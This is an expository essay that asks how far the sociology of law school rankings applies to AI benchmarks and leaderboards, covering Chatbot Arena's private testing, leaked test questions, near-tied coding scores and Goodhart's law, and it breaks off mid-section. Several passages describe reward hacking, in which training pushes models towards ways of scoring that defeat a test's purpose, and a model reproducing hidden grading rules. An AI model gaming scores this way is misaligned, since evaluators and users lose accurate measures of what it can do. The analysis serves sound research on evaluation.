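# How far the comparison with law school rankings holds for AI benchmarks and trained models

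## What reactivity means in the study of law school rankings

Reactivity occurs when people or organisations change what they do because someone is measuring them, which in turn changes the thing measured. The best-known sociological study of it concerns American law schools and their annual ranking by U.S. News & World Report. Writers on artificial intelligence describe something that sounds similar, in which companies that build AI systems pursue high scores on public tests, and the systems sometimes earn those scores in ways that defeat the point of the test. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the ranking changed the law schools.

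In an older sense of the word, introduced by the psychologist Donald Campbell in 1957, a measure is reactive when measuring changes the thing being studied. For example, if volunteers in a diet trial are weighed on the first day, some will eat less because they were weighed, regardless of the diet's effect. Campbell saw this as a flaw in the experiment, and careful researchers tried to design experiments that avoided it.

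The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this flaw in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), asking what a published measure does to institutions that must live with it year after year. The disturbance in a diet trial ends with the trial, but a ranking is public and comes out every year, and schools rebuild their admissions, budgets and jobs around it.

### The study and the ranking

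The evidence came from 136 open-ended interviews, including with deans and the administrators who compiled the figures. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, a published conversation, Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder (2021) recall that the project began after a former dean told Espeland how much the rankings were affecting law schools. They also recall that the rankings were still new enough for long-serving staff to describe the time before them. Some schools called the project fantastic but refused to take part because they were anxious about what the study might do to them.

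Interviews of this kind are good at showing how people understood their choices, but much weaker at measuring how far the rankings influenced them. A dean who blames the ranking for a new scholarship policy may be right, but law schools had other reasons to attract strong applicants, and interviews cannot show how much of the policy was due to the ranking.

At the time of the study, U.S. News combined four factors into one score. Reputation, measured by surveys of academics and of lawyers and judges, counted for 40%. Selectivity (admission test scores, college grades and the share of applicants accepted) counted for 25%, graduates' success in finding jobs for 20%, and faculty resources for 15%. U.S. News applied the same formula to every school. Espeland pointed out in 2021 that these included schools with quite different missions, such as training lawyers for public service.

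In 2022 the law schools of the University of Pennsylvania, Harvard, Yale and Columbia announced that they would stop sending data to U.S. News, yet Penn placed fourth in the 2026 ranking, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026). Of 198 accredited schools, 157 answered the latest survey, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*, and graduates' employment now makes up nearly 60% of the formula.

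### How a ranking changes a school

Espeland and Sauder explain the changes by two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people's reactions to a measure make its predictions or assumptions come true. The textbook example is a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money at once. Espeland and Sauder describe four versions of this mechanism in law schools.

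Outsiders such as applicants reacted to tiny differences between schools. The schools' underlying scores were so close that a fraction of a point could separate them by several places, and applicants looked at the places. The study describes two elite schools that competed for the same people. When their order in the ranking changed, applicants with offers from both switched their preference from one school to the other. The school that wins those applicants has better test scores to report the next year, so a gap that began as statistical noise becomes real.

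Old rankings also influenced new ones through the reputation survey. Respondents had to rate far more schools than they knew anything about, and last year's rank was the easiest information to use. Because their answers made up 40% of the formula, a school could keep its past position for years without doing anything to deserve it.

Funding worked in a similar way. Some universities considered rank when deciding how much money to give their law school, and a school with less money finds it harder to climb the rankings. Schools also changed to fit the formula. A school that had always admitted people partly on their work history might give more weight to test scores under pressure from the ranking, and after some years it would match the idea of a good school built into the formula.

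The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one shared scale, as prices do. In a ranking, a school known for its legal clinics and a school that supplies corporate firms become, say, number 40 and number 12. The numbers leave out most of what anyone knew about either school, which is why an applicant or a donor can use them without knowing anything about legal education. The scale also sets an exact distance between any two schools. Sauder recalled in 2021 that administrators all had a lot to say about what made their school special and were frustrated to see people attend to a single number. Looking back, Espeland thought the 2007 account had underplayed how numbers help to produce what they measure.

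Law schools moved resources towards whatever the ranking formula counted. They paid for scholarships for applicants with high test scores, brochures for the academics who filled in the reputation survey, and staff to track down graduates and record their jobs. The purpose of some work also changed, as career offices that had existed to advise students spent their hours on employment data. Ossandón and colleagues report that associate deans knew of colleagues whose universities had fired them because their numbers were too low, and that people with a talent for managing numbers were taking over such posts. They also report that universities asked candidates for dean what they planned to do about the ranking.

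The third effect was gaming, which means raising a score without improving the quality it should reflect. Some schools gave their graduates short-term jobs so that they would count as employed. Others steered applicants with weak scores into part-time programmes, whose students the formula left out. In Espeland and Sauder's most blatant example, 29 of 177 schools, about one in six, reported higher admission test scores to U.S. News than to their accreditor for the same students. Careless bookkeeping might explain some of the gaps, but only the scores sent to U.S. News could affect a school's rank.

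### What the account relies on

This explanation depends a good deal on five features of the law school case. Espeland and Sauder describe them in passing, as facts about their subject, and it is easy to overlook them when applying the idea to another field.

1. The ranked party is also the party that changes. U.S. News ranks a school, and that same school rewrites its admissions policy.
2. The ranked party interprets the measure. Deans read the formula, object to it, guess what their rivals will do and then act. The authors' premise is that people are "reflexive beings", who watch the world, make sense of it and adjust.
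3. Outsiders act on the rank. Deans did try to resist in the early years. They failed, Espeland said in 2021, because they had no control over who applied or where applicants chose to go, so that the people with the least power in the system ended up forcing the deans' hand.
4. One ranker dominates. A school cannot shop around for a kinder list that applicants will take as seriously, and it cannot really leave either. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, estimated in a post carried by TaxProf Blog (2026) that about 75% of the information behind the ranking was available before U.S. News published it, much of it from the accreditor's public disclosures.
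5. Places are zero-sum. When one school rises another falls, so a school that does nothing can still drop. Espeland described administrators who felt punished because a rival had adopted a practice they themselves thought inappropriate.

Interpretation matters most of the five. A cold thermometer cools the water it measures, which is reactivity in Campbell's sense, but the water does not interpret the measurement. Law schools, by contrast, change only because their deans read the ranking and fear it.

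### The comparison with AI

A *model* is a trained program. It consists of a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The *developer* is the company or research group that builds it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a benchmark represents some task or ability, and that a community of researchers typically chooses it as a shared basis for comparison. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of models. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes leaderboards that score models on fixed test sets from those, such as Chatbot Arena, that add up people's votes on the models' answers.

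Every benchmark is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly, and the gap between the two can be wide. Eriksson and colleagues cite a remark by the critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that, however well a model answers bar exam questions, lawyers do not spend their days answering them.

The usual link between the two fields is *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena that covers private testing by developers, among other things, uses Goodhart's sentence as its epigraph.

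Reactivity is broader than Goodhart's law, which describes only measures that get worse. The inflated test scores fit Goodhart's law, but the applicants who switched schools had the opposite effect. By following the ranking to a higher-placed school, they gave that school the stronger students and made the ranking more accurate. A writer who invokes Goodhart's law about AI benchmarks is therefore claiming only part of what Espeland and Sauder found, and would need separate evidence to show that benchmarks are also self-fulfilling.

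Eriksson and colleagues' review of about 110 studies comes closest to supplying the missing part. It lists gaming, with Goodhart's law, among nine families of problems with benchmarks. It also endorses the view that benchmarks are "performative", meaning they help shape the field they describe, because developers train, tune and apply models with benchmarks in mind. This resembles the way law schools changed to fit the ranking formula. Hind's *Gaming the Arena* (2025) adds competition for an audience, and uses "arena gaming" for something developers do in the hope of capturing attention.

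In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that AI developers and models learn what evaluators look for, just as standardised tests lead schools to teach to the test. They credit the sociology of quantification, the field in which Espeland and Sauder work, with the insight that metrics help to make what they measure. The role-by-role matching in the table below goes further than these writers do and is an inference from the two bodies of work.

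| Role | Law schools | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the score | The school | The model |
| Reads the score and has a stake in it | The school | The developer |
| Changes as a result | The school | The developer's plans, and the model through training |
| Publishes the measure | U.S. News, above all | Many benchmark makers and leaderboards |
| Acts on the rank | Applicants, donors, university leaders | Customers, investors, researchers |

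It is unclear how strongly outsiders act on AI rankings. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers and found that nearly all distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, an attitude familiar to law school deans. Yet seven of the eight said they chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. This small sample, recruited through one Canadian university department and its contacts, cannot settle the question for the whole market, and companies that buy AI services may behave differently. Still, law school applicants seem much less likely to be unfamiliar with the U.S. News rankings.

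The bigger difference is that a law school receives the score, worries about it and changes, whereas an AI benchmark scores a model and the developer reads the score and worries about it. Developers are organisations of people with rivals and reputations, so the premise about reflexive beings easily applies to them. Whether it also applies to a model is a separate question, and the answer may differ from case to case.

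Gasser and colleagues distinguish adaptation by the developer from adaptation by the model. Their example of the first is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test was over. Only the company needed to understand the test. A model, they add, can adapt without anyone studying the test protocol and planning a response, because benchmarks feed straight into the reward that the model learns to maximise.

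This is too strong as a general description. A benchmark affects a model only if someone at the developer puts it, or something very like it, into training or uses the scores to choose between versions. Running it on a finished model does not alter the model. Where the score directly drives training, though, Gasser and colleagues are right about a problem that the law school study did not have to address. The training procedure adjusts the model's numbers towards whatever earns reward, including ways of earning it that defeat the purpose of the scoring rule, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without anyone studying the scoring rule, whereas a dean had to read the ranking formula before a law school could game it.

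## How AI developers respond to leaderboards

A developer can do what a dean did: read the published measure, work out what moves it and spend accordingly. The law school account should therefore apply here if it applies anywhere in AI. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for rating players from the results of their matches. Each model has a strength, π, and the chance that model i beats model j is π_i / (π_i + π_j). The operators choose the strengths that best fit the votes, which lets them rank two models that were never compared directly.

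*The Leaderboard Illusion* is an audit of Chatbot Arena that covers about 2 million "battles" between models from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the auditors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they began after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Both Cohere and the site's operators, who disputed much of the audit, had a stake in the result.

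### Self-fulfilling effects

Law school applicants moved to whichever school ranked higher, but there is little evidence that customers and investors do the same with AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* asserts that benchmarks heavily influence funding decisions, though it counted votes and models, not purchases or investments.

In interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues, some researchers waited weeks or months before trying a model that had just reached the top of a leaderboard, and people who had found a good enough model tended to keep it. A small difference in rank probably matters less to researchers than to law school applicants, because a researcher can try out two models in an afternoon and an applicant can't do that with two schools.

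Rank mattered more in academic publishing. All three interviewees who work on language processing said peer reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top models. Those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy research reported no such pressure. One participant described reviewers asking why a study had not used a larger model, which the researcher's university could not afford to run. Such demands have a modest self-fulfilling effect because they keep highly ranked models in the literature.

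Old law school rankings also influenced new ones through the reputation survey. Chatbot Arena largely prevents this by hiding the models' names from voters, although a voter could try asking a model who made it, as the auditors did to identify the makers of unnamed models. In March 2026 the operators, now called Arena, also began turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into blind battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. Voters may have been loyal to the brand, or they may have preferred a reply whose style fitted the conversation. Arena added a term to its formula to estimate and remove this advantage.

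Universities gave more money to law schools that ranked well. The nearest equivalent on Chatbot Arena is data, since every battle gives the developer a real user's request to learn from. The site's operator, LMArena (later renamed Arena), confirmed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. A year later, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allowed extra battles for new and leading models.

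The auditors estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from Reka, a small start-up. Recent data is useful because visitors repeat requests. In January, they repeated 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 word for word.

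To see how much such data helps, the auditors trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. Another AI model judged the copy's answers against those of a Meta model. The auditors also tested each copy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam.

| Training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
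|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result does not show a gain of that size on the live site. The auditors note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but that correlation was measured across ordinary models and may not hold for one trained on the kind of request ArenaHard uses. The data very likely still gives some help on the live site. The auditors thought developers were probably already using the data this way, though they had no direct evidence.

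This loop has different results from the law school one. A school with more money can hire better teachers and improve in ways the formula doesn't count. Cohere's model improved at the kinds of tasks Arena visitors ask for, but not on the only other test the auditors used, a multiple-choice exam, which is a narrow check of its other abilities.

Law schools also changed to fit the ranking formula, and AI research changed in a similar way on a much larger scale. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this change from the 1950s to 2021 through interviews, archives and computational analysis. In the 1980s, after early AI projects had failed to deliver what they promised, American government funders pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Benchmarks measured this progress as accuracy on a set of examples.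 Peer reviewers had also considered whether a method was explainable, efficient or consistent with theory, but benchmark scores did not include these qualities.

Deep learning, which trains large layered networks on a lot of data, was unusually good at raising accuracy, and it crowded out other approaches. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. A later preprint on the same history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that this created a feedback loop, because researchers could not easily judge these opaque models by reasoning about how they worked and so relied on benchmarks even more.

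Of the four self-fulfilling effects, this is the closest match, but it is hard to say how much of the change benchmarks caused. Koch and Peterson also point to faster computers, larger datasets and spending by technology companies. They think the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it accepted narrow measures set by outsiders, so they do not describe the change as a simple decline. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts the ethical case against benchmarks but still treats their success in driving progress as undeniable. Both describe a better outcome than one would expect from Goodhart's law alone.

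### Near-ties on a coding leaderboard

The counterpart of commensuration is easiest to see on SWE-bench Verified, a leaderboard for coding agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in steps. Each agent tries to fix 500 real problems reported in public software projects. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of all 134 entries on the board as of 30 July 2026 and found near-ties. The entries date from 2023 to 2025, so these near-ties are not between the newest models.

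The top two agents had each solved 396 problems and six others had solved at most 14 fewer, yet the leaderboard ranked them 1 to 8. The top ten had all solved the same 285 problems and failed the same 51, so their results differed only on the other 164.

To test whether differences in rank reflected differences in ability, the researchers compared neighbouring pairs of agents in the top thirty on the problems that only one of the two had solved. Two equally good agents should split these about evenly. A typical pair had 61 such problems, and one agent solved just one more of them than the other. None of the 29 pairs showed a statistically significant difference, and detecting one between a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 similar problems. On a larger set of 2,294 problems, where the agents' abilities varied far more, the same method found significant differences in 14 of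 23 neighbouring pairs. The method can therefore detect real differences, though failing to find one does not prove that two agents are equal.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and controls what it does next. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 problems with one scaffold and 317 with another. That is a gap of 29.8 percentage points, while only 8.8 points separated the first agent from the thirtieth. The scaffold may not account for the whole gap, because the teams that built better scaffolds may also have put in more work generally.

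This closely resembles the case of law schools separated by a fraction of a point, except that the law school study also documented applicants changing their minds. Liu and colleagues believe that buyers and researchers often take small gaps on leaderboards seriously, but one cannot tell from published test results whether they do.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The clearest parallel with law schools is gaming the rankings. Chatbot Arena lets a developer enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, see its score and withdraw it, so a developer can enter several versions and release only the one that scores best. Each score contains some luck because it is based on a limited number of votes. The highest of several scores will therefore be too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

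Between January and March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the auditors found 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from university laboratories. Versions on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* omits Meta's name but adds that the model the company finally published entered the leaderboard in second place.

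Cohere then tried the method. It entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but a developer still gains an advantage by publishing the copy that happened to score higher. LMArena has a stronger case about the size of that advantage. In their simulation, the auditors put it at about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 versions in another, and the result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimated 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after release.

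As new votes come in, the effect of luck on a version's score fades, but a version that is better at pleasing Arena's visitors keeps its advantage. LMArena regards helping developers find that version as a service, and it is one if visitors' votes reflect what other users need.

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that was tuned to appeal to human voters and differed substantially from the model it released to the public. In a statement quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they would change their rules. Law schools did something similar when they reported one set of test scores to U.S. News and another to their accreditor.

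The two sides also disagreed about fairness. The auditors thought only some developers knew about private testing, while LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could enter as many versions as the system could handle. LMArena also accused the auditors of undercounting open models, whose share of the leaderboard it put at 40.9%. The revised audit's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6% of the data, so little of that dispute remains. The auditors had a stronger complaint about retired models. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena had listed only 47 as retired.

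The operators have since fixed some of this. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025 and promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model.

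The auditors mainly demanded that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to, say, three private versions at a time. Arena still sends private results only to the developer and sets no fixed limit on versions. Private testing is routine on the site. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

### Leaked test questions

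Contamination is harder to classify. It occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so the model can score well by recalling them. A developer may have added them to raise the score, which would be gaming. Or a program that gathers text from the web may have picked them up by accident, in which case nobody was reacting to the benchmark.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained to be assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, in order and with the right answers. One copied a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model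 reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer exactly, ignoring spacing and capitalization.

They did this for 20 benchmarks and then recalculated each model's average score, counting every answer to a leaked question as wrong. HumanEval, which appears in the table, is a set of programming problems.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
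|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Baidu's model fell from first place to last. It had also leaked 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The adjusted score can understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. The search can also miss leaks, because a model may have been trained on a question without writing it out.

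Qin and colleagues found weaker signs of leaks in finished agents. In one task, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the permitted ranges of all four voices, which appeared only in the hidden program that graded the answer. An AI judge identified 9 of 63 tasks on which the model stated possible hidden rules of this kind while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

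In "benchmaxxing", unlike a leak, a developer trains a model on material resembling a benchmark but not on the test questions themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an example. Its success rate fell from 83.8% on 89 coding tasks to 68.0% on altered versions of them, though the alterations may also have made the tasks harder. Benchmaxxing fits the comparison with law schools well, because someone has to study the benchmark and decide to train for it.

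A leak alone does not show whether anyone decided to train on test questions. If a model recites the questions in their original order, that suggests its training data contained a copy of the test file, but a web scraper can collect a whole file as easily as a person can add one. A developer may also suspect that its data contains test questions and not look very hard for them. The low figures for Tencent and DeepSeek suggest that a developer can avoid most of the problem.

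A developer's motive matters for assigning blame and for whether a penalty would deter anyone, but much less for correcting the score. Qin and colleagues want developers to report how they removed test questions from their training data and to publish scores adjusted for leaks. Both steps would help whether or not the leak was deliberate.

### Where developers have more freedom than deans

Law schools had one dominant ranking, whereas a developer announcing a model can choose among many benchmarks and leave out those on which the model did badly. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks developers highlight serve as "flexible narrative devices", more useful for positioning a product in the market than for measuring it. Many of these benchmarks supposedly measure general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics.

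Espeland and Sauder expected rankings to have weaker effects where several compete or where the measures can be revised. AI only partly fits the first expectation. A developer that dislikes one benchmark has less reason to reshape its work around it than a dean had with U.S. News. But having many benchmarks lets developers publish only flattering results, so a reader learns less from any one score. Some benchmarks are also hard to ignore. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes Chatbot Arena in 2025 as the de facto standard for comparing models.

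AI measures can also change quickly. On 30 September 2026 Arena rewrote its score for how well agents respond to correction, because the old version gave no credit to an agent that got things right the first time. Less than two weeks later it replaced another score that had a similar flaw, and many models moved in the rankings. U.S. News has changed its formula too, but schools had at least a year to adapt to each ranking. Arena may change a score before a developer has finished training a model to suit it.

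The other difference is that a law school can change in response to its rank and still be the same institution when next year's ranking appears, with a new class of students and perhaps a new dean. A finished model doesn't change, so its developer responds through the next model or the choice of which version to release. That response requires people to read the leaderboard, whereas an accidental leak of benchmark data can happen without anyone thinking about the benchmark.

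## Thomas and Uminsky's argument and the evidence on overfitting

One explanation might cover both deliberate tuning for a leaderboard and accidental leaks of test questions. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) trace many of AI's failures to its reliance on metrics, meaning anything people can measure and express as a number. Their argument has three steps.

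1. A measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, as Goodhart's law holds.
2. Training a deep learning model makes a measure the target by definition. The training procedure adjusts the model's numbers, written θ, to reduce a cost function J(θ), which typically reflects how badly the model does on its training examples.
3. AI therefore heightens whatever dangers come with pursuing a measure.

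Both versions of the article recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects. The version in the journal *Patterns*, *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (2022), also recommends external audits. It puts the argument more strongly, claiming that current AI methods have "weaponized" Goodhart's law.

Thomas and Uminsky use "metric" for two different things. Hours watched is a number YouTube's managers chose to pursue, while a cost function is a number a training program reduces. They accept that the two uses are not identical but consider them closely linked. They also treat reward hacking separately because it usually concerns "the algorithm's internal behavior", whereas they mainly study systems that mix people and algorithms. Their evidence is therefore mostly about people, although the second step of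 their argument is about machines.

### Three kinds of failure

In some of their cases, people gamed a target. In the 2000s, England's health service set hospitals a target for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. In several American states, teachers and principals altered students' test scores after officials began judging teachers by them. Honest teachers could then lose their jobs, because students who arrived with inflated scores appeared to get worse in their classes.

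These cases closely resemble the law schools and are good evidence for Goodhart's law. But nobody needed a trained model to game the targets, so the cases cannot show that AI makes the problem worse.

A model that was supposed to predict strokes failed for another reason. It had largely learned to identify people who used a lot of health care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, whose work Thomas and Uminsky describe, found that its best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The medical records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, not who had suffered one, and getting a diagnosis required access to a doctor, time off work and the right tests.

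No patients had changed their behaviour because of the model, and the records were already a poor measure of strokes before anyone trained on them. A doctor would probably have noticed that colonoscopies do not cause strokes, which supports Thomas and Uminsky's advice to involve people who know the subject.

YouTube's video recommendations had both problems. Google treated hours watched as a sign that viewers were happy. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argues that this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who think the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. People also try to push their content up the recommendations with fake clicks and followers.

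In April 2019, Chaslot found that YouTube was recommending a video from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, alongside an unusually wide range of channels. He saw this as evidence that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm. The number of recommendations cannot show intent, though, and the video had only about 55,000 views.

### When a failure needs a strategist

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for. Only one of these, adversarial failure, requires another party with its own aims.

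| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors | The top scorer among many equally good models |
| Extremal | The proxy follows the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | The person using the measure intervenes and breaks its link to the goal | A teacher who simply changes the grades |
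| Adversarial | Other people pursue their own aims through the measure | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The hospitals belong in the last row. The stroke records fit best in the first, because a diagnosis depends on access to doctors as well as on having a stroke, and Manheim and Garrabrant count such ignored causes as extra error. One critic, in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about regressional failure and thinks any definition that includes it becomes very broad.

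Regressional failure is also often mild. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as M = G + error, where M is the measure and G the goal. If G and the error both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, something that scores 10 points above average on M is, on average, 5 points above average on G. The measure exaggerates the difference, but things with higher scores still tend to be better.

That reassurance depends on very large errors being rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how common extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Long-tailed discrepancies, where extreme values are more common, favour the strong form. The first step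 of Thomas and Uminsky's argument therefore needs a condition on the tail that the familiar wording of Goodhart's law does not include.

### The case for a single mechanism

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the best case that these failures are one problem, which they call proxy failure. They expect it when a process rewards or selects things according to a proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy that do not serve the goal.

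In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents for rat tails. Live rats without tails soon appeared, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty.

John and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in addiction. Dopamine is one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action, and many drugs raise it without providing the benefits that usually come with it. The brain then strengthens the connections that lead to more drug use, without any intent to cheat. They also cite machine learning as evidence that proxy failure does not require intent.

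They claim only that the two conditions create a pressure, which other forces can hold back, as when a company that rewards its staff for useless work goes bankrupt. They also concede that they do not know what a formal model of the single mechanism would look like.

One commentator, Bartlett, objected that deliberate human choice should not be equated with natural selection, which has no purpose. John and colleagues replied that they claimed only a "functional equivalence", which explains why proxy failure can occur in both. This is a good answer to the question of whether failure requires intent, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy, since the threat of a fine may deter a hospital manager but cannot affect a lucky test score.

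In another commentary, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) warn that the idea of proxy failure should not obscure the other harm that proxies do. Law school career offices, for example, would have lost hours to collecting employment data even if every figure had been accurate.

### Whether several metrics restrain training

Using several metrics makes sense when people are the ones gaming them. Thomas and Uminsky cite the management writer Likierman, who observed that gaming several metrics at once is much harder than gaming one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for instance, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

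Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, also suggests combining imperfect measures, as well as keeping metrics secret, randomising them and choosing them after the fact. Academics who don't know which metrics a tenure committee will use have less reason to distort any one of them, although they may reasonably find this unfair.

Training usually requires a single number to improve, so a developer with three metrics might add them together:

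R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃

Each m is a metric and each w is its weight. The weights determine how much of a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another. If they are equal, an answer that gains 10 points for sounding helpful and loses 8 for accuracy counts as an improvement. Training will push the model towards such answers if they are easier to reach than accurate ones. Three metrics may be harder than one for a person to keep track of, but not for a model.

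Thomas and Uminsky warn against combining several metrics into one score. The U.S. News formula combined four factors this way, and law schools still gamed parts of it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using multiple metrics leads to similar dynamics.

Averaging metrics reduces the role of luck. If four equally reliable metrics have independent errors, their average has half the typical error of one. Averaging does not correct for something that all the metrics miss. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the intuition that leaving some of what people value out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses its resources optimally.

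A developer would probably do better to keep some metrics out of training and have people check them before release. Thomas and Uminsky also mention the quantilizer, a proposed system that picks at random among good options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This reduces performance somewhat, and it depends on knowing which ordinary actions are safe.

### How luck inflates a test score

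Training targets a measure called the cost function, but researchers usually judge the finished model on a test set of examples held out from training. The test score becomes a target only when people repeatedly use it to choose or tune models. The resulting inflation in test scores is called adaptive overfitting.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define its size as the adaptivity gap:

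adaptivity gap = L_D(f) − L_S(f)

Here f is the model and L is its loss, which can be the share of questions it gets wrong. S is the test set, and D is the population of questions it was drawn from. A positive gap means the test makes the model look better than it is.

Suppose 100 models take the same 500-question test. Each would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Chance typically moves a score by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2 percentage points. The highest score will usually be about 2.5 times that amount above the average, or roughly 75%. The model with that score has a loss of 0.25 on the test and 0.30 on the population, a gap of 0.05, and it will score about 70% on new questions.

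With 50,000 questions, the winner's excess shrinks to about half a point. The number of models matters much less than the number of questions. If 10,000 models took the 500-question test, the best would score about 78%.

Nobody in this example has reacted to anything. The models stayed the same, and whoever picked the winner did not need to read any of the questions. This is the simplest form of regressional failure, and honest developers will run into it as often as dishonest ones.

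### Tests that survived years of use

Researchers had been reusing popular test sets for years, so they had good reason to fear that adaptive overfitting was widespread. Roelofs and colleagues looked for it in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset.

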